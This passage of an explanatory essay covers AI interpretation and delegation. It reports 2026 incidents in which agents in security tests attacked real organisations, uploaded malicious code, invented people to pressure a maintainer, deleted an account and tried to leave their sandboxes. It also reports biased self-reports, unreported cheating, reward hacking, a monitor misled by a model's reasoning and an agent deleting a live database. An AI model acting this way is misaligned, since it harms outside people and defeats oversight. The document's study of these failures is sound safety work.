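These findings support MIRI's central distinction, that a model can have the right interpretation available and still do something else, and that better understanding alone does not prevent this. They fit MIRI's picture of the danger less well. Bensinger's genie pursues one mistaken goal with complete consistency, whereas today's models act on what people mean most of the time and depart from it more under some conditions than others. One participant in the 2023 debate described the problem in a way that fits this evidence better. He wrote that current models do care about people's preferences in some sense, and that the problem is to get powerful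 ones to care robustly, with nothing else competing and under much stronger pressure to achieve results.

Reward hacking does little to undermine Barnett's conclusion about value identification, because he never claimed that models care about human values. It does weaken one of his supporting observations, that GPT-4 carries out people's intended instructions. That observation fairly describes how models handle ordinary requests, but it is less true of an agent that cannot solve a programming task after hours of work but could still pass its tests.

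The AISI result creates a further difficulty for him. He distinguished a usable function from mere understanding because a machine might lie or stay silent, and the models did not reliably report their own cheating. Their judgement of good and bad was therefore often unavailable to people who asked about the models' own conduct, though it may be as available as he said on questions about anyone else's.

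Developers could therefore have a second model, with no part in the task, judge the result. This is close to the short program that asks GPT what is good, and it should catch a memorised table passed off as a compiler. But if developers also train the agent to satisfy the judge, training becomes a search for whatever the judge approves, as with the smile recogniser. GPT-4's sensible answers to ordinary questions are little evidence of how reliable the judge would be under that search.

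## Test agents that mistook real systems for part of an exercise

A clear instruction can still lead to harm if the agent following it is wrong about its surroundings. Breaking into a computer is harmless in an exercise built for it but usually a crime elsewhere. In 2026, several AI agents taking security tests attacked real people and organisations. In most cases, the agents wrote during the attack that their targets were part of the test.

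Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such incidents, which involved seven runs in total. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a practice machine and find hidden information. The instructions told the Claude models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions did not say which machines were in scope, and Anthropic had switched off the filters that block hacking in its released products. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and nobody intervened.

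### Three readings of the same situation

Whether an agent may attack a machine in such an exercise depends on whether the machine is real and, if it is, whether its owner has agreed to the attack. The models made mistakes at different steps of this judgment.

Claude Mythos 5 mostly wrote that it was in a simulation. Early in its run, it noticed that a public software library behaved like the real one, and wrote that uploading harmful code to the real library would be an attack on the outside world and not okay. It then decided that the internet it could reach was probably simulated, partly because it did not recognise the certificates securing its connections, which were genuine, and because the systems gave the year as 2026. It eventually uploaded the code. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Anthropic thinks all fifteen belonged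 to security companies that scan new software. One of the systems leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's live database.

After its practice machine shut down, an unreleased research model of roughly the same ability spent about 50,000 tokens of reasoning testing whether the internet was real. It found genuine certificates, but some replies seemed too fast for a real connection, and it concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It therefore assumed that neighbouring machines on the network were targets set up for other contestants, and broke into one. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

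Claude Opus 4.7 found a company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target, and correctly wrote that the website and its users were real. Because of the name and because the exercise network could reach the company, it assumed that the company was part of the exercise, then downloaded users' records and deleted an account. The same mistake about this company occurred in three other runs of the exercise.

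The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has studied less closely. The model never wrote that it was in a simulation, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated outsiders' machines as part of the exercise. It had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to give up, but the quit command did not work.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its first account

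Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) said that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. The main evidence was the reasoning the models wrote as they worked.

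In September, Anthropic withdrew this account. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said. It now blames recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could do harm. It also blames biased reasoning, which means reading evidence selectively so that it favours continuing with the task.

Biased reasoning is hard to tell from an honest mistake, because both can produce the sentence "this is a simulation". An honest reader who has been told that there is no internet should also distrust the first signs of one. The usual rule for updating on evidence shows how far that excuse goes:

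odds of real after n signs = odds of real before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Each L is how many times likelier a sign is on the real internet than in a simulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the instructions make a simulation a thousand times likelier than the real internet, and that each sign is twice as likely on the real internet. After ten independent signs, the two are about even, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Twenty such signs, far fewer than the nearly 1,900 actions Mythos 5 took, make the real internet about a thousand times likelier.

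A reader that supposes the simulation is perfect never has to change its mind. A perfect replica of the internet would produce the same signs as the real one, so every L is 1 and no sign counts against the replica. But such a replica should start with extremely low odds, because building one is close to impossible. The research model relied outright on the perfect-replica explanation, and Mythos 5 relied on it to some extent when it described its surroundings as a very elaborate simulated internet.

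To check how strong the signs were, Anthropic showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 each result from the incident in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The fresh instances judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only three results, about 1%, as real. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%. When Anthropic ran the same test on the research model's period of deliberation, fresh instances judged 66% of the results to be real, compared with 31% in the original run.

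So both models could recognise the signs that the systems were real. The comparison is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the fresh instances had not read that there was no internet, and even an unbiased reader who thought real systems very unlikely would explain away individual signs. But an unbiased reader should not become more confident that it is in a simulation as those signs accumulate, and Mythos 5 apparently did. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to the upload, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That fell to about 15% by action 250 and to near zero by the time the model published the harmful code.

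Some of the changes in its answers had nothing to do with the evidence. When a run grows too long for a model to take in, the software replaces the record with a summary. After the second summary, the share of answers acknowledging real effects rose from near zero to about 40%. Describing the question as a private note that operators would not read raised the share from 13% to 27%, although Anthropic considers this a fairly small effect.

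Follow-up questions often made the answers worse. In one exchange the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. Anthropic asked this kind of question whenever the model had admitted some chance of real harm. In 56% of cases the model then said it was certain that everything was simulated, and it stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%. When two answers contradicted each other, at least one cannot have been an honest report, though Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

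The researchers also looked for doubts in the model's internal activity, using a tool that translates it into sentences. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, the translation included a statement that something was real. Because the translations sometimes contain invented details, Anthropic treats this as weak evidence of doubt.

### Editing the evidence and running the model again

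Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 went ahead because it believed it was in a simulation, by checking whether weakening that belief held it back. Anthropic cut the record of the run at a chosen point, edited the evidence just before it, and let the model continue from there many times. When the model was about to commit to the upload, clearer signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. In one continuation, it wrote "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

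When Anthropic inserted a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulation, the model no longer completed the upload by its original route in any run. In 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model's behaviour therefore depended on its interpretation of where it was only when the evidence allowed no other interpretation, and most evidence of this kind is at least somewhat ambiguous.

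The research model's actions matched its stated belief much more closely. Replacing the real company's name with an invented one cut the rate at which it backed off to zero, and starting its reasoning with a sentence saying that the situation was real raised the rate to 100%. But the model seldom concluded on its own that the situation was real. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which it had recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The July account presented the model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign about newer models, but the replays suggest that the decision was mostly luck.

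For Opus 4.7, more proof that the company was real made almost no difference, as expected, since the model had already identified it as real. The model acted against the company in 69% of the unedited replays and in 67% when Anthropic added a record showing that the business was years old. A banner on the company's system prohibiting access cut this to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading pages or data. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero. When Anthropic asked the model whether it had authorisation, 75% of its answers were yes. When Anthropic then asked who had given it, the model answered every time that it had none, though it had hardly ever raised the question itself.

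Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's runs and, near points where the model had taken harmful actions, inserted a clear reminder that only the machines named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic calls this effect momentum and saw the same pattern in the other two models.

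These experiments have limits. A replay begins from a record full of the model's earlier misconduct, which may itself prompt more, and another model graded most of the results. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between edited and unedited runs than in any single rate.

### The same model at AISI

Mythos 5 also targeted real people during AISI's tests, in which staff had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

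According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent reached that project because coincidental matches led it to mistake two unconnected developers for legitimate targets, although it had written that the site hosting their work was probably real. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes more of its reasoning. The agent at first ruled out one approach because harming the real world was "completely off the table". After much wavering, it wrote that the consequences were real and carried on.

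Part of the explanation is that, in a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task could not be solved within the rules. But AISI found the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed. In August, AISI wrote that it could not be certain when the agent had understood that its actions affected real people.

A follow-up in October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes experiments in simulated copies of the original test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* explains that the researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model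 attacked about as often as before. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people, so it knew what people meant but did not act on it.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's experiment, in which one plain statement stopped the original plan. The position of the statement may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement right before the model's next action, while AISI put the information in a summary of earlier events, and the scope reminders had shown how quickly an instruction loses its effect. It may also matter that Anthropic's statement described a machine and AISI's described a person. The model could accept that a site was real and still write that the people on it were playing roles.

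AISI found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated but, according to The Indian Express, never for concluding that they were real. The mistakes all favoured carrying on with the task, which suggests bias rather than carelessness, since a careless reader would make mistakes in both directions.

Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and AISI saw the same behaviour from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a range of similar scenarios. Mythos 5 appears to be an extreme case, though. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs in which the model went beyond the test. According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, the assessment found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point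 in the record, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a different kind of case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip alone does not show how the model interpreted its situation. It may have thought the website was a mock-up, or known it was real and assumed the task permitted a submission, or not considered the question. Telling which is right would require replays like those Anthropic ran on the other incidents.

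### How often it happens in a copy of the scenario

Four incidents are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built a simulated exercise that models could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. A second test, outside cybersecurity, gave models tasks they could not finish without probing or breaking the boundary of their sandbox, the sealed environment they work in.

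| Model | Severe harm in the exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the two newest models, did much better than Mythos 5 in both tests. But in the exercise they did no better than Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to leave its sandbox, though Sonnet 4.6 ranks higher in its figures.

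The rates are probably higher than ordinary tasks would produce, because another model ran each scenario and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear permissions. A deeper problem is that the scenarios really were simulated. In every harmful run, the model had written that something about the situation was fake. For Mythos 5, this was the whole environment in 76% of those runs and only the people or bots in the other 24%. A model that noticed clumsy, machine-written messages from a supposed human would be right to conclude that the human was fake, and its conduct would then be weaker evidence of how it treats real people.

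XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better in these experiments because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. If awareness is the reason, the improvement might disappear outside a test.

### Which of these mistakes a person might make

Nobody has put people through the same exercises, so any comparison is partly guesswork. A person would almost certainly have made the first mistake. If the organisers tell you that you have no internet connection, you will assume the first website you find is part of the exercise, even if it looks real, because designers try to make their simulations realistic.

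Attacking the wrong company is also a fairly human error. A locksmith hired to test the locks at the Harbour Café could easily go to a different Harbour Café. But most locksmiths would stop and call the client when they found strangers' belongings inside, whereas Opus 4.7 continued after finding real users' records.

The later mistakes of Mythos 5 are harder to imagine in a person. Its plan involved hunting for money to pay for a phone number, and Anthropic thought even in July that a human participant going to such lengths would probably have realized this was no longer just an exercise. People also explain away awkward evidence when deep in a project, but they would be unlikely to conclude that someone had copied the entire internet, because they know roughly what that would cost.

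People can also get out of an exercise more easily, since they can ring the organisers or go home. In one replay, Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. The model always quit within four turns of finding its practice machine gone. Some apparent misreadings may therefore come from a setting in which every other reading leads to failure.

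### Why the tests before release missed it

A language model has good reason to suspect that it is working in a replica, because developers often train models in replicas. Anthropic, for example, trains its models on many tasks set in mock websites or applications. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly tasks that involved operating a computer screen, the model justified a reckless or dishonest act by writing that the setting was simulated. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. The settings were indeed simulated, so these tasks could not teach the model when that assumption is wrong. Similarly, the photos used to train the network in the tank story never showed a tank in sunshine.

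Anthropic did not find a single cause, and the behaviour became less frequent during Mythos 5's training. But it did find one decision that probably made the problem worse. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The other left these tasks out because Anthropic had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. In tests, the version without them behaved slightly worse, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls removing the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, while the released model averaged 4.1.

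The tests before release had never included an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no solution within its scope. They also did not reproduce runs of thousands of turns, in which Mythos 5 had time to talk itself out of its early doubts. Such tests share a weakness with the training, because when every test is a simulation, a model that treats every doubtful situation as a simulation is always right, and testers can easily excuse what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has written that nothing is real.

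Monitoring during the tests could have caught behaviour that they were not designed to detect. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in the summer's incidents at different organisations. But a monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning can repeat the model's mistakes. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When it was given only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

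## When to rely on a system's interpretation

Anthropic could replay a run many times to find out why a model had misread its situation, but most people who use an AI system see only a few of its answers before deciding which tasks to give it. They are justified in relying on it if they have good reason to expect it to interpret those tasks correctly, given how much harm an error would do.

The cost matters because one bad error can cancel many good readings. Suppose that a right reading is worth 1 and a wrong one costs c. If the system reads a case correctly with probability p, handing it over gains on average

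p − (1 − p)·c

Relying on a system's interpretation is worthwhile on average only when its probability of being right, p, is above c / (1 + c), where c is the harm from a wrong interpretation divided by the benefit from a right one. If the harm and benefit are equal, the system has to be right more than half the time. If the harm is 20 times the benefit, it has to be right more than about 95.2% of the time.

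Suppose a parks office receives 100 questions about what its rules allow and can use either of two systems to answer them. In this invented example, system A is right on 80 of the questions and system B on 90. Staff have a good sense of which questions A tends to get wrong, so they give it only 60. B's answers impress them so much that they give it 90 of the 100.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
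| Right on all 100 questions | 80 | 90 |
| Questions handed over | 60 | 90 |
| Right on those | 57 | 81 |
| Wrong on those | 3 | 9 |
| Net value if an error costs 1 | 54 | 72 |
| Net value if an error costs 20 | −3 | −99 |

B is better if an error costs less than 4, and A is better above that. Staff withheld 17 of the 20 questions that A would have got wrong. Their selection didn't help with B, which was right on 90% of the questions they gave it and 90% of all the questions. If an error costs 20, the office should answer the questions itself, because even A's 95% accuracy is just short of what is needed.

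### How people guess where a system will succeed

A study by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) bears on whether people overrate the better system. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* reports 18,972 examples of how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Each respondent estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law and moral philosophy to tracking players who swap positions in a soccer match. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, so the researchers sought out pairs that would.

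They then trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to predict these revisions, and used it to estimate how confident people would be in each of eight models on each question. A model scored higher when people were confident about questions it got right and doubtful about questions it got wrong, with extra weight on the wrong ones when errors were more serious. With equal weights, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. It still led when people needed to be 90% sure before relying on an answer, which corresponds to giving wrong answers nine times the weight of right ones. When they needed to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392.

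That last gap is small and rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the exact ranking may not mean much. It seems safer to conclude that GPT-4's much greater ability no longer gave it an advantage once errors were heavily penalized. The score then depends almost entirely on how confident people were about questions the model got wrong, and on those questions they were about as overconfident in GPT-4 as in Alpaca.

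Some of these misjudgements are understandable. Llama-2-70B correctly worked out how much of each extra dollar of income people spend, and respondents who saw this became more confident that it could do a sum with small whole numbers, which it got wrong. Nearly every person who can do the first can do the second. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) notes that people are good at this kind of guess when the answers come from another person but poor at it when they come from a language model. The potemkins described in the earlier section mislead people in the same way, since a good definition leads people to expect good use.

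Nobody seems to have repeated the survey with 2026 models. The mistakes will have changed, since current models rarely fail at small sums, but more recent experiments suggest the habit remains. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, with its accuracy set separately for each task. People who finished one task 10 points more confident in the assistant began the next one 3 to 4 points more confident, although the tasks had little in common. Within a task, they revised their beliefs in the right direction but at about half the rate the evidence justified.

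Someone might start out 70% confident in an assistant's accuracy, about as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers, seven of them right. They then see ten more, four of them right. A full update would lower their confidence to 55%, since eleven of the twenty answers were right, but updating at half that rate would lower it only to 62.5%. Beliefs about accuracy were also the main influence on whether people accepted the assistant's output, so a belief that lags behind the evidence leads people to delegate too much or too little.

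Choosing between systems is no easier. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people could delegate to either of two AI agents, Data-AI or Prompt-AI. Most (82%) picked the one they expected to do at least as well as the other. But those who picked Prompt-AI believed, on average, that it was the better agent, though it was worse.

Employees may also delegate too much even if everyone's beliefs are accurate, because they save effort while the organisation bears the errors. With system A at an error cost of 20, the office loses 3 points on 60 questions, or 0.05 per question, but a clerk who values the saved effort at 0.1 per question will still hand them over. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) models this situation, and there the excess delegation grows as the AI's ability becomes more uneven across tasks.

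### Testing the cases one will hand over

A system can be tested on a random sample of the cases one means to hand over, rather than trusted on a guess. If an error does 20 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the error rate must be below 1 in 21. To be 95% confident of that, one needs a sample of at least 62 cases with no errors. The sample must also resemble the cases that come later. Borderline cases are rare in most samples, so they need a separate test.

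A good way to test borderline cases is to compare two that differ in one respect and see whether the verdict changes. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) includes 48 such pairs among its 156 short scenarios. In each scenario, an assistant can act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In one pair, a user asks the assistant to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder, and the proposed action is to move a thumbnail to the Trash in one scenario and to delete it permanently in the other.

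Pochampally wrote a crude rule that mostly looks for risky-sounding words. It agreed with the human verdicts on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models tested. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models shifted in the intended direction in 46 to 71% of them. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so its high score is weak evidence about keyword rules in general. The results do show that a system can score well on a list of cases while ignoring the features that ought to decide them.

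Rewording the question is just as easy, and the results vary greatly between models. Across five equivalent ways of posing the same decisions, the rate at which models chose to act varied by at most 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 52.5 for the small open model GPT-OSS-20B. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that some older models' answers did not consistently match people's when moral scenarios were reworded. Neither kind of test improves a system, but both help the user decide which cases to keep.

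The right answers for a test should also come from more than one person. Pochampally used three computer science students. Each agreed with the other two on 74 to 80% of scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 5's score varied by up to 25.3 points depending on whose verdicts it was compared with. An office manager who tests a system only against her own judgement may reject a good system or approve one that shares her quirks.

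Asking several people also shows where no single answer is right. When the user had not requested the proposed action, the share of students' votes for going ahead fell from 80.6% to 52.8%, and every model's rate of acting fell by at least 78 percentage points. The models treated the missing request almost as a prohibition, while the students were split. Three students are too few to show what the public thinks, but a split like this suggests that the assistant should check with the person it is working for.

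### Whether assistants ask

Asking is worthwhile when the expected loss from a wrong guess is greater than the trouble the question causes. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) takes this approach, valuing a question by its expected effect on the user's final result. Suppose an assistant's best guess is 80% likely to be right, and a right result is worth 1 to the user. If a wrong result does 1 unit of harm, guessing yields 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so a question that settles the matter is worth asking if the user's time and annoyance amount to less than 0.4. If a wrong result does 20 units of harm, guessing yields 0.8 − 4 = −3.2 on average, and the assistant should ask unless the question would cause more trouble than the whole task is worth.

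Older models rarely asked users to clarify ambiguous questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten of them, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also flagged many clear ones. When simply given the question, they asked what the user meant at most about 5% of the time, and even less when also given relevant Wikipedia passages.

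Newer models ask for clarification more often, but how often varies widely between them. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks with missing information, giving each a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Asking more is not always better. *LHAW* (2026), which used another model to grade the questions, found that GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31% of theirs.

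A model's answer about what it would do is also a poor guide to whether it will check with the user. Pochampally first showed the ten models a proposed action and asked for a decision, then gave them the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model checked with the user less often when carrying out the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause of the drop is unclear because the two set-ups differed in several ways, including that the tool version never mentioned permission. An office that wants to know whether an assistant will check with users has to observe it carrying out tasks.

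The kind of information missing from a request also matters. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and operates its tools) on 48 tasks, for a total of 20,160 runs. They left out the goal, some necessary context or a restriction, and counted a run as successful only if the agent finished the intended task without breaking any of the original restrictions.

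| What the instructions left out | Finished the task | Succeeded | Estimated success if users had answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Some context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| A restriction | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The last column is an estimate, because nobody answered the agents' questions. When an agent asked a question during a run, Huang and colleagues replaced that run's result with the average result for the same task under complete instructions. This assumes that the user's reply would have supplied everything missing.

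The zero for missing restrictions looks worse than it is, since the agents were judged by rules that nobody had told them, and some of these a careful person might have broken too. But it shows where questions don't help. An agent without a goal can tell that something is missing. An agent that lacks a restriction sees a complete task, so it has no reason to ask and finishes about as often as usual. The remedy is to write the restriction down. With full instructions, 98.7% of runs kept to the rules, and three models that Pochampally tested with explicit written policies made between 97.3% and 100% of decisions correctly. (These were short tasks. In the long runs of the cybersecurity incidents, a reminder about scope lost much of its force within a few turns.)

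When a request leaves out details, a system that states an assumption and carries on can still give a poor answer. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from research questions and gave them to three agents that search the literature and write long reports. Most often the agents didn't notice that anything was missing, and when they did, they usually stated an assumption. In three of four comparisons, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports where the agent had noticed nothing. The agents may have been more likely to notice the worst gaps, so this doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm, only that it didn't prevent the loss of quality. The citations gave no warning either, because they supported the claims about as well as before in reports that no longer answered the user's question.

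Developers can train models to ask clarifying questions when instructions are vague. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether a question was needed in 83.95% of all cases, vague and clear. According to *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), training quickly improved how two small models chose between asking and answering, but using the user's reply remained their weak point.

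Copying people would not be the right goal when handling ambiguous references. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working together through dialogue seldom asked about an ambiguous reference, even when not asking led to wasted effort later, whereas models sometimes did. People can reasonably guess when a partner is there to see the mistake and object, but an assistant working alone overnight has no such partner.

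### Mistakes that can be undone

Reliance can also become warranted if errors do less harm. If the office could easily reverse all nine of system B's mistakes, so that each lost 1 point instead of 20, B's result would rise from −99 to 72 without any improvement in its readings. But staff have to notice a mistake before they can reverse it. If they catch only half, each mistake loses 10.5 points on average, and B still loses 13.5 points overall, while A gains 25.5.

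It would be unwise to leave the precaution to the agent. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting an old branch of a project, in 2,208 wordings, with permission prompts switched off. Some wordings named the exact object and others referred only to "the old one". In 55.8 to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, depending on the agent and model, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required. The agents were barely more hesitant when there were signs that the action would affect a shared system and could not be undone. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the live database and its backups.

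When Pochampally's models only had to judge a proposed action, they approved it 17 to 63 percentage points less often if it was irreversible. These were other models and tasks, and some of the paired actions differed in more than reversibility, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, a Trash folder and withholding the backup password both protect data whether or not the agent considers the consequences.

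The usual safeguard for actions that can't be undone is a prompt asking the user to approve each one, but repetition weakens it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic's own test, reported by the software vendor Hyrax, in which people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and an automated classifier caught 937 (89%). People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had a commercial reason to prefer the classifier, because fewer interruptions make its product more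 useful, but one would expect anybody to catch fewer as a session went on.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes before starting work. People seem to read plans but approve individual steps with little review, so an assistant that saves its questions for the plan and the irreversible steps should get better answers. Irreversible steps may be rare enough for this to work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, and according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, only a tiny fraction of actions were irreversible, such as sending an external message.

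### Repairing a misunderstanding in conversation

Users notice some misunderstandings only when they see the result. Wen and colleagues collected 203 cases in which junior researchers rewrote a question after reading an agent's answer, and 176 of the rewritten questions added information. Some of these researchers may not have known that the detail mattered until they saw an answer without it, in which case no question beforehand would have prompted them to give it.

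In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025) explain why this kind of repair is harder with an AI system than with a colleague. In their example, a person asks a system to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The system produces bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted bold shapes and less text. Both are reasonable readings. Two people would sort this out by comparing alternatives and explaining what they had in mind. A user who sees only the finished poster has to guess which part of the system's reading was wrong. If the user asks for something "less childish", the system might remove the cartoons but leave all the text in place and spoil the colours, which were fine.

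Subramonyam and colleagues propose that a system should show how it interpreted a request as well as its output. If asked for an "appealing" poster, it might list colour, lettering and imagery, and the user would notice that the amount of text was missing. The user could then add it, rank readability above novelty, or say that the poster should resemble one in a children's museum. Similarly, if a system applying a park rule reported that it had read "vehicle" as "anything with an engine", a warden could correct that before the system turned away a mobility scooter. The proposal is a framework for designers, and they did not test whether people who use it get better results. They also acknowledge that the listed interpretation may differ from whatever actually produced the poster.

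### Why another AI is a weak stand-in for a human reader

All these checks take people's time. A second AI could replace the human reader, but this works only if it gets confused where people do. Researchers already use simulated users when they train assistants to ask questions, because a simulated user can answer any number of them.

Experiments on reading give reason to doubt that AI systems interpret text as people do. *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities*, an article from the US National Science Foundation, describes a study that tracked people's eyes as they read sentences like "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion". Readers at first think the hiker came across a dog, and have to start again when they reach "was". Language models were good at predicting how long people paused at a surprising word when they kept reading, but bad at predicting what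 happened when people got lost and went back. People spent an extra 584 milliseconds rereading, and no model predicted more than 29.

The article gives the example of an assistant that tells someone how to put up a shelf. Its instructions may not make clear whether to drill before or after finding the stud in the wall. A second AI could understand them easily and judge them clear, even though the person following them doesn't know which to do first.

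A model that writes hard-to-read text is presumably a poor judge of whether such text is hard to follow. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) compared the writing of nine recent models with human writing of similar kinds. All nine used more rare word combinations and more sentences in which a lifeless thing does something that normally takes a living one, such as a pattern that "bites". Both features are known to slow readers down. Clark and colleagues suspect that training rewards short, dense text, and when they trained a model with a penalty on length, its phrasing became less like people's. They counted difficult features but did not time anyone reading, so the study does not show how much harder the text is to read. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on most of the measures, so the tendency is not fixed.

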